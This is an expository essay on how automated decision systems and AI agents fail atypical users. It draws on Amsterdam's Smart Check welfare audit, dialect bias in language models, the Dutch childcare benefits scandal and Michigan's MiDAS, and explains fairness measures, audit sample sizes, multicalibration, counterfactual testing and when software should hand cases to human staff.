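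Whether an agent's errors are spread across customers or always affect the same ones matters a great deal to a shop. Suppose an agent handles 97% of requests correctly, and each customer contacts it ten times a year. If the errors fall at random, about 26% of customers will meet at least one, and most of them can try again. If the agent always fails the same 3% of customers, they get no correct service all year, while everyone else meets no errors. The success rate is 97% in both cases, but repeating each test conversation would reveal the difference, as long as the test includes the customers whom the agent fails.

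### Stereotypes about dialect speakers

A language model can also be biased against people because of their dialect, even if it doesn't fail at any task. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They had 350 Wikipedia passages in dialect translated into standard German, so that both versions had the same content. They then gave each model passages from two imaginary writers, one in dialect and one in standard German.

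In one test, the model had to match each adjective in a list to one of two writers. In the other, it had to make decisions about the writers, such as which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. Each decision scored +1 if it matched the stereotype and −1 if it went against it, so an unbiased model would average 0. On education decisions, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91, which means it followed the stereotype about 95 times in 100.

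The bias was weaker for nearly every trait when the models read standard German with random errors instead of dialect, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain it. Telling the models that the writer spoke a dialect usually produced a stronger bias than showing them the dialect itself.

The test forced the model to choose between two people, so it shows the direction of a model's bias but gives little evidence of how often a shop's agent would act on it. An agent could process a Bavarian customer's return correctly while rating her as poorly educated. That would matter if the same model also decided whose complaint looked credible or who should get a refund without proof. The retail test would not detect this bias, because it checks only the records and the required information.

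An agent can also fail dialect speakers without stereotyping them, simply because it doesn't know a word. In *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (2025), Fintan Burke describes a radio presenter testing Derby City Council's AI assistant on air in her Derbyshire dialect. It struggled with words such as "mardy", which means complaining, and "duck", a term of affection. Burke also reports research showing that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave vague or wrong answers to people who wrote in African American English, and that typing errors could make the answers worse.

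The two faults call for different tests, and better models may affect them differently. A more capable model will probably know more dialect words. But when Bui and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same family, the larger one usually showed more bias. In decisions based on dialect passages, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Holtermann told Burke that developers can train such biases out of a model, but they would first have to test for them.

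## Fairness audits and Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Developers can test for bias with a fairness audit, and Amsterdam carried out an unusually thorough one on Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications investigators should examine. The city found bias in the first version, corrected it and tried the new version on real applicants. It stopped the trial in November 2023, after the new version showed bias against different people.

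### Three measures that can conflict

An auditor calculates three rates for each group. The selection rate is the share of the group that the system flags. Precision is the share of those flags that are right. The false flag rate is the share of people in the group with nothing wrong whom the system flags.

A system can look fair on one of these measures and unfair on another. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and serious errors are twice as common in group A's applications. The difference may be innocent, since people with foreign pensions or irregular pay have more to fill in and so more to get wrong. The model flags three-quarters of the applications with serious errors in both groups.

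| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with serious errors | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 50 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| False flag rate | 16.7% (100 of 600) | 6.3% (50 of 800) |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a blameless applicant from group A is 2.7 times as likely to be investigated as one from group B. The city could equalize the false flag rates by flagging 83 more blameless applicants from group B, but the share of correct flags in that group would then fall to 53%.

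No amount of care in building the model removes this conflict, because the measures are tied together:

false flag rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × catch rate

Here p is the share of the group's applications that contain serious errors, and the catch rate is the share of those applications that the model flags. If two groups have the same precision and catch rate but different values of p, their false flag rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters most.

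### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch tax authority had scored claims for childcare benefit with what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Over six years the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. In September 2026 the foundation handling claims for extra compensation was settling about 300 a month and needed to settle 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Any count of the victims is uncertain. Hart van Nederland's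 *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague also held the state liable for harm to a victim's children, a ruling that van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

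### How Smart Check chose applications

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It estimated that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Applicants can end up in debt because they have to repay any benefits they were overpaid (Trouw, *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*, 2025).

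The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the project with the newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review, whose article the Pulitzer Center carries as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to place some trust in the officials, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but the arrangement is still a useful model for auditing public systems from outside.

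Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model sent applications that scored above 0.56 to investigators. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one official would then check whether the application needed investigating, another would investigate, and a third would decide.

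The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen and judged those cases, so the model could learn their prejudices, and the city admitted that the judgements were partly subjective. The cases also differed from ordinary applications, since more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

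### Bias in the first version

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives enough detail to compare several measures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False flag rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

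The city chose the measure in the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a reasonable aim, but the measure makes the gap look smaller. It divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group, including those whose applications did need investigating. Judging by the figures, these made up about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones. On the city's measure, the model was 29% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. Among people whose applications were in order, it was 70% more likely to do so. By precision, the model did worse on Dutch applicants, since a larger share of its flags on them were wrong.

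The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of people of Western nationality, and men at a rate 14% higher than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way, which few organisations do before introducing a model. It found that the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals instead.

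### Reweighting and the live pilot

The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Their method adjusted the link between nationality and past findings, whereas earlier methods gave extra weight to rare or badly served people. The developers gave more weight to faulty applications from people of Western nationality and less to faulty applications from people of non-Western nationality. They did the reverse for applications without faults.

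To see how such weights work, suppose 1,000 training cases include 600 Western applicants, 270 of them with faulty applications, and 400 non-Western applicants, 240 of them with faulty ones. The fault rates are 45% and 60%, and 51% overall. The usual method weights each case by the number of cases of its type there would be if nationality and faults were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Each faulty Western case then gets a weight of 306 ÷ 270 = 1.13, and each faulty non-Western case gets 204 ÷ 240 = 0.85. After weighting, both groups have a fault rate of 51%, so the model gains little by using any input as a substitute for nationality.

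The reweighted model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally on the city's chosen measure. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did a gap the city had not examined, between the false flag rates of full-time parents and people without children. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

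The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the city had expected, and it was no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that needed investigating. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also treated women and Dutch applicants worse.

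Lighthouse Reports found the reversal hard to explain. The developers had probably set the threshold too low, because they used data in which faulty applications were heavily overrepresented. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags but would not necessarily have removed the difference between groups.

The gap may also have been partly due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, about the level in the earlier tests, a 22% increase would mean it wrongly flagged 18.3% of the women. Even if the model treated both sexes equally, a gap at least that large would appear in about one in 13 pilots of this size. The model's actual bias may therefore have been smaller or larger than the city thought.

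### Whether the audit worked

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. He later told councillors that he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another year of testing, but accepted that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating.

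One view is that the audit worked, because the city found bias and stopped before the model had affected many people. The project cost an estimated €535,000, which is little compared with the cost of the childcare scandal. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was still uneasy about the outcome because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff.

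Others argue that no audit could have made the system acceptable. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, said the city had used every tool of responsible AI on what was "fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, officials should not judge citizens by patterns in other people's past behaviour. The city's Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had asked the city to drop the experiment in March 2022. One of its objections was that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

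Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, told the university's news site Cursor that preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened (*Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*). According to the university's 2026 report *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical fairness measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

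The city was right to stop, mainly because the model performed poorly. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding errors, so it had no benefit to outweigh its bias. If it had worked as well as the early tests suggested, the choice would have been much harder, because the caseworkers were biased too. De Zwart's objection would still have applied, but it applies nearly as well to a caseworker's hunch.

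The pilot also showed how much an audit depends on which groups it checks. The journalists found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and a spokesperson confirmed that the city had not looked at this. The number of addresses an applicant had was also one of the model's inputs. A bias against people with an unusual number of addresses, such as someone who had moved repeatedly to escape a violent partner, would have been even harder to notice because people don't tend to think of them as a group.

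In a 2024 letter to councillors, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam said that it could not prevent caseworkers' bias altogether because everyone is biased. It planned to add random checks to those that staff make on suspicion, to find out how large a part bias plays. This is a good idea because an office that investigates only suspicious cases learns nothing about the errors of people it never suspected. But the city also said that it does not record applicants' religion or origin, so that these cannot influence a decision. Without those records, an auditor cannot test for bias on either trait.

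The Algorithm Register still includes the claims the city made before the pilot. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but describes it as treating most groups more equally than the existing process and assessing applications better than staff do.

### How many people an audit needs

Even an auditor with a complete list of groups may have too few people in some of them. Suppose a system has an error rate of 5% for most users and 10% for users with a certain trait. By the usual convention, an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of seeing one that does not exist. The number of people needed in each group is then:

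n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.05, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people. If one user in 500 has the trait, the auditor needs about 216,000 cases to find that many.

| Error rates compared | People per group | Cases if 1 in 50 has the trait | Cases if 1 in 500 has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 3% | 16 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 21,600 | 216,000 |
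| 6% and 5% | about 8,200 | about 410,000 | about 4.1 million |

The formula assumes groups of equal size, but an auditor of a large system usually has far more people without the trait than with it. If the error rate for everyone else is known almost exactly, about 185 people with the trait are enough, but finding them still means checking over 90,000 cases. Large differences take far fewer cases to detect, so HMRC would have needed only about 140 to find its problem in Northern Ireland.

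Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024. About 70 of them would have a trait found in one person in 500. If the city checked all 70, it could reliably detect an error rate of about 15% or more, but not one of 10%. In a pilot of 1,600 applications, the city would expect to see three such people.

The groups get even smaller when an audit combines traits. De Zwart warned that a model corrected for nationality might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The data the city analysed for Lighthouse Reports covered sex, age, nationality and parenthood. With two sexes, four age bands, three nationality groups and three kinds of parenthood, there are 72 combinations, so a pilot of 1,600 people would average about 22 in each. An auditor who tested all 72 at the usual 5% significance level would also expect three or four false alarms.

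An organisation can recruit atypical users as testers instead of waiting for them to turn up in its ordinary data. Test calls from 430 people with a particular speech impairment would provide as much information about their error rate as 216,000 ordinary calls. This works for a phone line or a shop, where testers can make realistic requests, and any standard that requires testing with disabled people could include it. It is much less practical for welfare fraud, because testers would need real financial histories and somebody would need to know the correct decision for each one.

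### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a method for dealing with many overlapping groups at once. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency. For example, of all the applications that score 0.6, about 60% should turn out to be faulty. Multicalibration requires the same within every group on a long list, for every score v:

|average outcome among members of the group who score v − v| ≤ α

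Here an outcome is 1 for a faulty application and 0 for any other, and α is the largest error the developers will accept, such as 0.1. The list can include every combination of recorded traits that a simple program can describe, so nobody has to name a group such as migrant mothers in advance.

A second program searches for a group whose scores don't match how often its members send faulty applications. Suppose it finds 200 mothers who all score 0.6, although only 80 of them (40%) sent faulty applications. The program lowers their scores to 0.4, then searches again because 0.4 may no longer be accurate for everyone who now has that score. The search always ends because each correction reduces the average squared error by at least α² times the share of people it affects, and squared error cannot fall below zero.

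This guarantee partly answers de Zwart's objection about overlapping groups, but it requires enough data about each group. To judge whether 50% or 60% of a group's members with a given score had faulty applications, developers need about 96 members with that score. Ten score bands require about 960 people per group, or 480,000 cases in total for a trait found in one person in 500. The guarantee therefore excludes groups below a minimum size, and many atypical users belong to those groups.

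Even with more data, multicalibration also does not ensure that a model can distinguish faulty applications from the others. If 20% of a group's applications are faulty, a model that gives every member a score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify the faulty ones. Calibrated scores also do not equalise false flag rates between groups with different rates of error, because of the conflict described above. The program can form groups only from recorded facts.

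### Changing one detail at a time

A counterfactual test makes up for a shortage of rare cases by creating them. The tester copies a case, changes one attribute that should not matter, and compares the two results. *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a student project that applied the same principle when training a model, so that switching a person's background from non-Western to Western would not change the result.

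*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applied such a test to language models that grade call centre staff. The models read a transcript and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee acknowledged the customer's concern. Managers may use the results in decisions about pay and promotion. The researchers took 3,000 real transcripts and altered one of 13 attributes at a time. For example, they changed "John" to "Sathya", added a remark that the employee used a screen reader, or put the employee's past scores at the top. Another model checked that each altered conversation still meant the same thing.

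Their main measure was the flip rate, the share of paired verdicts that differ:

flip rate = number of pairs with different verdicts ÷ number of pairs

Across the 18 models, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Showing the model an employee's past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts. Larger models generally changed their verdicts less often, but accuracy was a poor predictor of consistency. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

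The test measured how employees were treated, but a company could use the same method on a customer refund agent. Testers can add a remark about a screen reader to all 3,000 transcripts, however few real employees use one, so they can measure a flip rate of 5.4% to within about 0.8 points. A fairness audit would need a very large workforce to match that precision.

A high flip rate can occur without bias against a group. If 100 verdicts in 1,000 change when "John" becomes "Sathya", the rate is 10%, whether all 100 went from pass to fail or 50 went each way. In the second case neither name does worse on average, but the verdicts are arbitrary. A tester needs to count the two directions separately, and should also run some unchanged transcripts twice, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same text.

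The method works best for attributes that a tester can change without changing anything else, such as a name. Many differences between people involve several things at once. Someone with dysarthria speaks more slowly, gets misheard and has to repeat things, and adding a sentence about a speech impairment to a transcript reproduces none of that. Simulated shoppers were a poor guide to real ones for much the same reason.

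A tester also has to think of the right attribute to change. Moving Danielle Johnson's payday by a few days would have exposed the fault in her Universal Credit, but a tester would have had to suspect that paydays mattered, since no list of protected traits includes them. Changing her sex would have made no difference to her payments.

A counterfactual fairness test can pass a system because of an error. When Arkansas's software left out diabetes, adding the condition to a person's record would not have changed their weekly hours of care, so a test on disability would have counted that as a pass. To catch such errors, testers need a separate list of changes that should alter the result, written by people who know the condition.

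## Passing uncertain cases to a person

No audit can list in advance every kind of person a system might fail, so many operators also rely on staff to catch errors case by case. The software decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a person. This helps atypical users only if the software passes on the cases it would get wrong and the staff can correct the errors.

### Confidence and thresholds

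A trained model that sorts cases usually gives each possible answer a probability, and developers treat the highest probability as the model's confidence. The operator sets a threshold, and the system passes any case with lower confidence to staff. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors among the cases the software decides, but more work for staff.

The best threshold depends on what a staff review and an error each cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that the cheapest policy is to escalate whenever confidence is below:

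threshold = 1 − (cost of a staff review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs £6 and an error costs £24, the confidence threshold is 75%. At that level, one automatic decision in four is wrong, so deciding automatically costs £6 on average, the same as a review.

The formula assumes that staff always get the answer right and that the model is calibrated. But a model can be calibrated on average and still be far too confident about a small group. If it is 90% confident in that group's cases but gets only 60% of them right, it will decide those cases itself, at an average cost of £9.60 each.

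### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold also ignores how good the staff are. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, describe a model that is unsure about a type of melanoma without pigment. Passing those patients to a doctor makes things worse if the doctor is even less accurate on them. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the results of the whole system, including what staff decide:

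total loss = Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × model's lossᵢ + sᵢ × staff's lossᵢ]

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model passes case i to staff and 0 if it decides the case, and a loss measures how wrong a decision is. Ordinary abstention replaces the staff's loss with a fixed penalty, which amounts to assuming staff do equally well on every case.

Suppose a model is right about 60% of applicants with foreign pensions and 60% of applicants with several part-time jobs, while staff are right about 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. If the system passes on every case where the model is less than 75% likely to be right, both groups go to staff. A model that has learned to defer also takes staff accuracy into account, so it would pass on the applicants with foreign pensions and decide the others itself. It would also pass on fewer people from a group that staff are biased against.

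Madras and colleagues tested the idea on partly synthetic data with simulated decision makers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then showed how to use samples of an expert's decisions to train both the model and a second function that chooses between the model and the expert. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) objects that this kind of training needs a human decision on every training case, which is often impractical. Training the two together can also leave the model unable to give useful advice on the cases it passes on, because it stops learning from them.

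An office may have very few past decisions about any one kind of atypical user. If staff decided ten such cases and got nine right, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, which is too wide a range to show whether staff or the automated system should decide the next case.

### Confident errors

Take the 10,000 users again, 200 of them atypical, and suppose the software passes the 1,000 cases it is least confident about to staff:

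| | Typical users | Errors | Atypical users | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 9,800 | 294 (3%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Passed to staff | 950 | 150 (16%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Decided by software | 8,850 | 144 (1.6%) | 150 | 60 (40%) |

When the software passes uncertain cases to a person, the error rate among its automatic decisions falls from 3.7% to 2.3%, which an operator could fairly report as an improvement. It passes on a quarter of atypical users, compared with about a tenth of the others. But its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right about an atypical user, so the error rate for the atypical users it keeps does not fall. Because the rate for typical users does fall, the atypical users' error rate goes from 13 times the typical rate to about 25 times.

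Software can give a wrong answer with high confidence because an unusual case may look like a common one in the data available to it. A model's confidence tends to be low when a case falls between two familiar answers. For the caller who asked how to prevent an overpayment, the software had 84% confidence in its answer about repaying one, so a threshold below 84% would not have sent that caller to a person.

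Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. They trained standard models on five sets of photographs, X-rays and text, each containing a misleading clue. In the X-ray set, models had to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. A model can therefore learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need treatment.

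As the researchers let the models abstain more often, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. For the group that each model served worst, accuracy fell steadily on one dataset and both rose and fell on three. On the fifth, where models judged whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

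Jones and colleagues also proved that, for certain distributions of confidence, a group's accuracy rises with abstention if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. The atypical users above start at 60%, so their accuracy would rise a little under those conditions. But on two of the datasets with mixed results, the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, rose at first, and then fell.

Abstention helped every group when the researchers used group DRO, which trains a model to do well on the worst-served group. But this method needs group labels, and few operators could supply them for atypical users.

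These models are now old, but later work has found related problems. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, showed that a minority's results can also worsen when a model that predicts a number, such as weekly hours of care, abstains on uncertain cases. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, showed how to adjust an existing model so that it abstains without adding disparities between groups, but someone still has to specify the groups.

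Too much abstention is also a risk. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that this creates two tracks, in which people from under-represented groups wait longer and depend more on which official they get. They would rather show staff every prediction, with a warning on uncertain ones, but say it is unclear whether this would improve decisions. Atypical users can face both problems at once, as in the table, where 50 of them join a slower queue and 60 others get a quick wrong answer.

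### Whether language-model agents pass on the right cases

A chat or phone agent built on a language model often has to decide when to transfer someone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate, usually with some indication of how accurate such predictions are. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than escalate once its accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only at about 91%.

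The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy, 80%, was close to the true 78% only because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one set of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one set of online comments.

This fault is partly fixable. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how much an error cost and had it reason for longer, it chose correctly 87% of the time, up from 65%. They also trained a small model to work through the cost calculation, and it chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not seen in training. Its success rate fell to about 84% without the clue about accuracy, which nobody has for an unusual request.

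*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 132 customer service cases, 34 of which the agent had to escalate to a person. Scores ranged from 23 to 94 out of 100. An agent that never escalated would mishandle about a quarter of the cases, so the best models probably recognise most cases that need a person. But the cases follow a written policy and the customers are simulated, and other agents have done worse with real people than with simulated ones.

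Phone calls are harder. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a test by the company Veris AI, tried 14 voice systems on deliberately difficult calls from simulated callers to an electricity company. The systems completed 29% of the calls correctly, but transferred only 4% of calm callers and 8% of angry ones. The designers meant the agent to handle every call alone, so it was not necessarily breaking its instructions, but its failures rarely led to a transfer. In 54% of the calls that the caller thought had succeeded, the agent had got something wrong, such as the amount of a payment.

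An agent with a narrower job can do better. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports on a system built for such customers. When its developers tested it on invented scenarios, more than 90% of its hand-offs were appropriate, and it made more than 90% of the hand-offs it should have.

The operator's instructions can also delay a transfer. In the fictional bank of *τ-Knowledge* (2026), an agent that believes it can help must keep trying, and may transfer the customer only after the customer has asked for a person four times. This rule is a sensible way to limit unnecessary transfers, which *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) counts as errors, but it is bad for someone whose problem the agent has misunderstood, because the agent will believe it can help.

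### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's experience shows that involving staff can make a large difference but may still not be enough. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims and set penalties. According to Associated Press (2017), a first review of 22,427 cases that the software had decided without staff found that 93% were wrong.

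The state later reviewed every case in which the person had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The cases sent to investigators may have differed from the others, so the gap is not an exact measure of what the investigators contributed. Even if they accounted for all of it, they left in place nearly 10,000 findings that the state later withdrew. Most of the people in those cases had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud.

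An earlier report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains why staff missed so many errors. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of the cases that involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year.

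Someone who had worked for only part of the quarter therefore appeared to have hidden wages while claiming benefits, and an investigator looking at the same quarterly figure would have seen the same thing. Only a weekly breakdown from the employer could settle the matter, and the agency had trouble getting employers to provide one. During the review, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer provided the breakdown, so some of the people it cleared may have been guilty.

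In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it had received information only after making its decision. So almost all the errors came from facts that staff did not have and could not have found by reading the file more closely.

### Deference to the machine's answer

Even staff who have the facts may not use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions. An older study by Skitka and colleagues found that flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid.

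Effort seems to be part of the reason people leave wrong suggestions uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An official who can confirm a refusal with one button but must fill in a long form to overturn it is in much the same position.

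People do not always defer to machines, though. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), wrong advice from a machine misled 9.0% of a sample of the American public but only 3.9% of West Point cadets. The cadets did not have a similar advantage in accepting correct advice. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that gave child protection workers an algorithm to help them choose which families to investigate. The workers did not follow it mechanically, and injury admissions among children fell by 21%. This is strong evidence that staff and software can do better together, at least where trained workers make the final decision and can use what they know about a family.

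### What staff need

Staff need to receive a case early enough to help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an August 2024 trial on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Workers supervised an AI agent that handled routine chats, and took over when monitoring software prompted them to or when they noticed a problem themselves. The study compared 11,069 of these chats with similar ones that workers handled from the start.

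| What happened | Share of chats | Length of chat | Rating out of 5 | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem the agent could not solve | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer |
| No one took over | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

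Workers repaired technical failures well, but did badly when the software waited until a customer was visibly annoyed before passing them on. In those cases they also tried less hard, sending fewer messages and asking for less information. Customers with unusual problems may well end up in this group, after the software has answered the wrong question several times. Repeat contacts fell by three points after workers chose to step in, which is weaker evidence than the other figures but suggests that operators should let staff do so.

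Staff also need the missing facts, or the time to find them. After HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, its temporary staff had little information besides a travel record. In Michigan, old cases took up a third of the agency's workload in 2014, and the backlog was expected to continue, according to the trade publication Government Technology. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that software agents also handled complaints much better when they had the customer's full story from the start. Otherwise they often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. Giving staff the customer's own words as well as the software's summary would at least let them notice a misunderstanding.

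Staff who review a case need the authority to act on the facts. Arkansas's nurses lost that authority when a formula began setting hours of care. Some cases also have no single correct answer. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) gave four models returns requests that depended on vague wording, such as whether an item was "unused". The models disagreed about identical cases, and simulated customers with agreeable personalities got worse results than extraverted or neurotic ones. Human annotators disagreed too, so a person would not necessarily have found the right answer. But a member of staff with discretion can ask the customer for more information, make an exception and record the reason.

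### The cost of a person

Operators object that staff are expensive, which is a serious concern because saving staff time is the main reason to automate. The voice systems that Meyer and colleagues tested cost between $0.05 and $0.63 a call, excluding phone charges and hosting, while fifteen minutes of an employee's time costs $5 at $20 an hour. Longer queues for staff also hurt the people the hand-over is meant to help.

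The staff time needed depends a good deal on what triggers the hand-over. Suppose each review takes 15 minutes and there are three ways to choose cases from the same 10,000 users. The first selects the 1,000 low-confidence cases. The second lets users ask for a person, and half of the atypical users and 5% of the others do so. The third assumes the operator somehow knows who is atypical.

| Reason for passing a case on | Cases | Errors among them | Atypical users' errors | Staff hours per error |
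|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1,000 | 170 | 20 | 1.5 |
| User asks for a person | 590 | 55 | 40 | 2.7 |
| Operator knows who is atypical | 200 | 80 | 80 | 0.6 |

Letting users ask for a person takes nearly twice as much staff time per error found as a confidence threshold does, but it finds twice as many of the atypical users' errors with 41% fewer reviews. An operator that compared the two policies only by staff hours per error would choose the threshold. An operator that knew exactly who was atypical would need the least staff time per error, but no operator knows this. Random checks, like those Amsterdam planned to add, could help an operator get closer to that knowledge.

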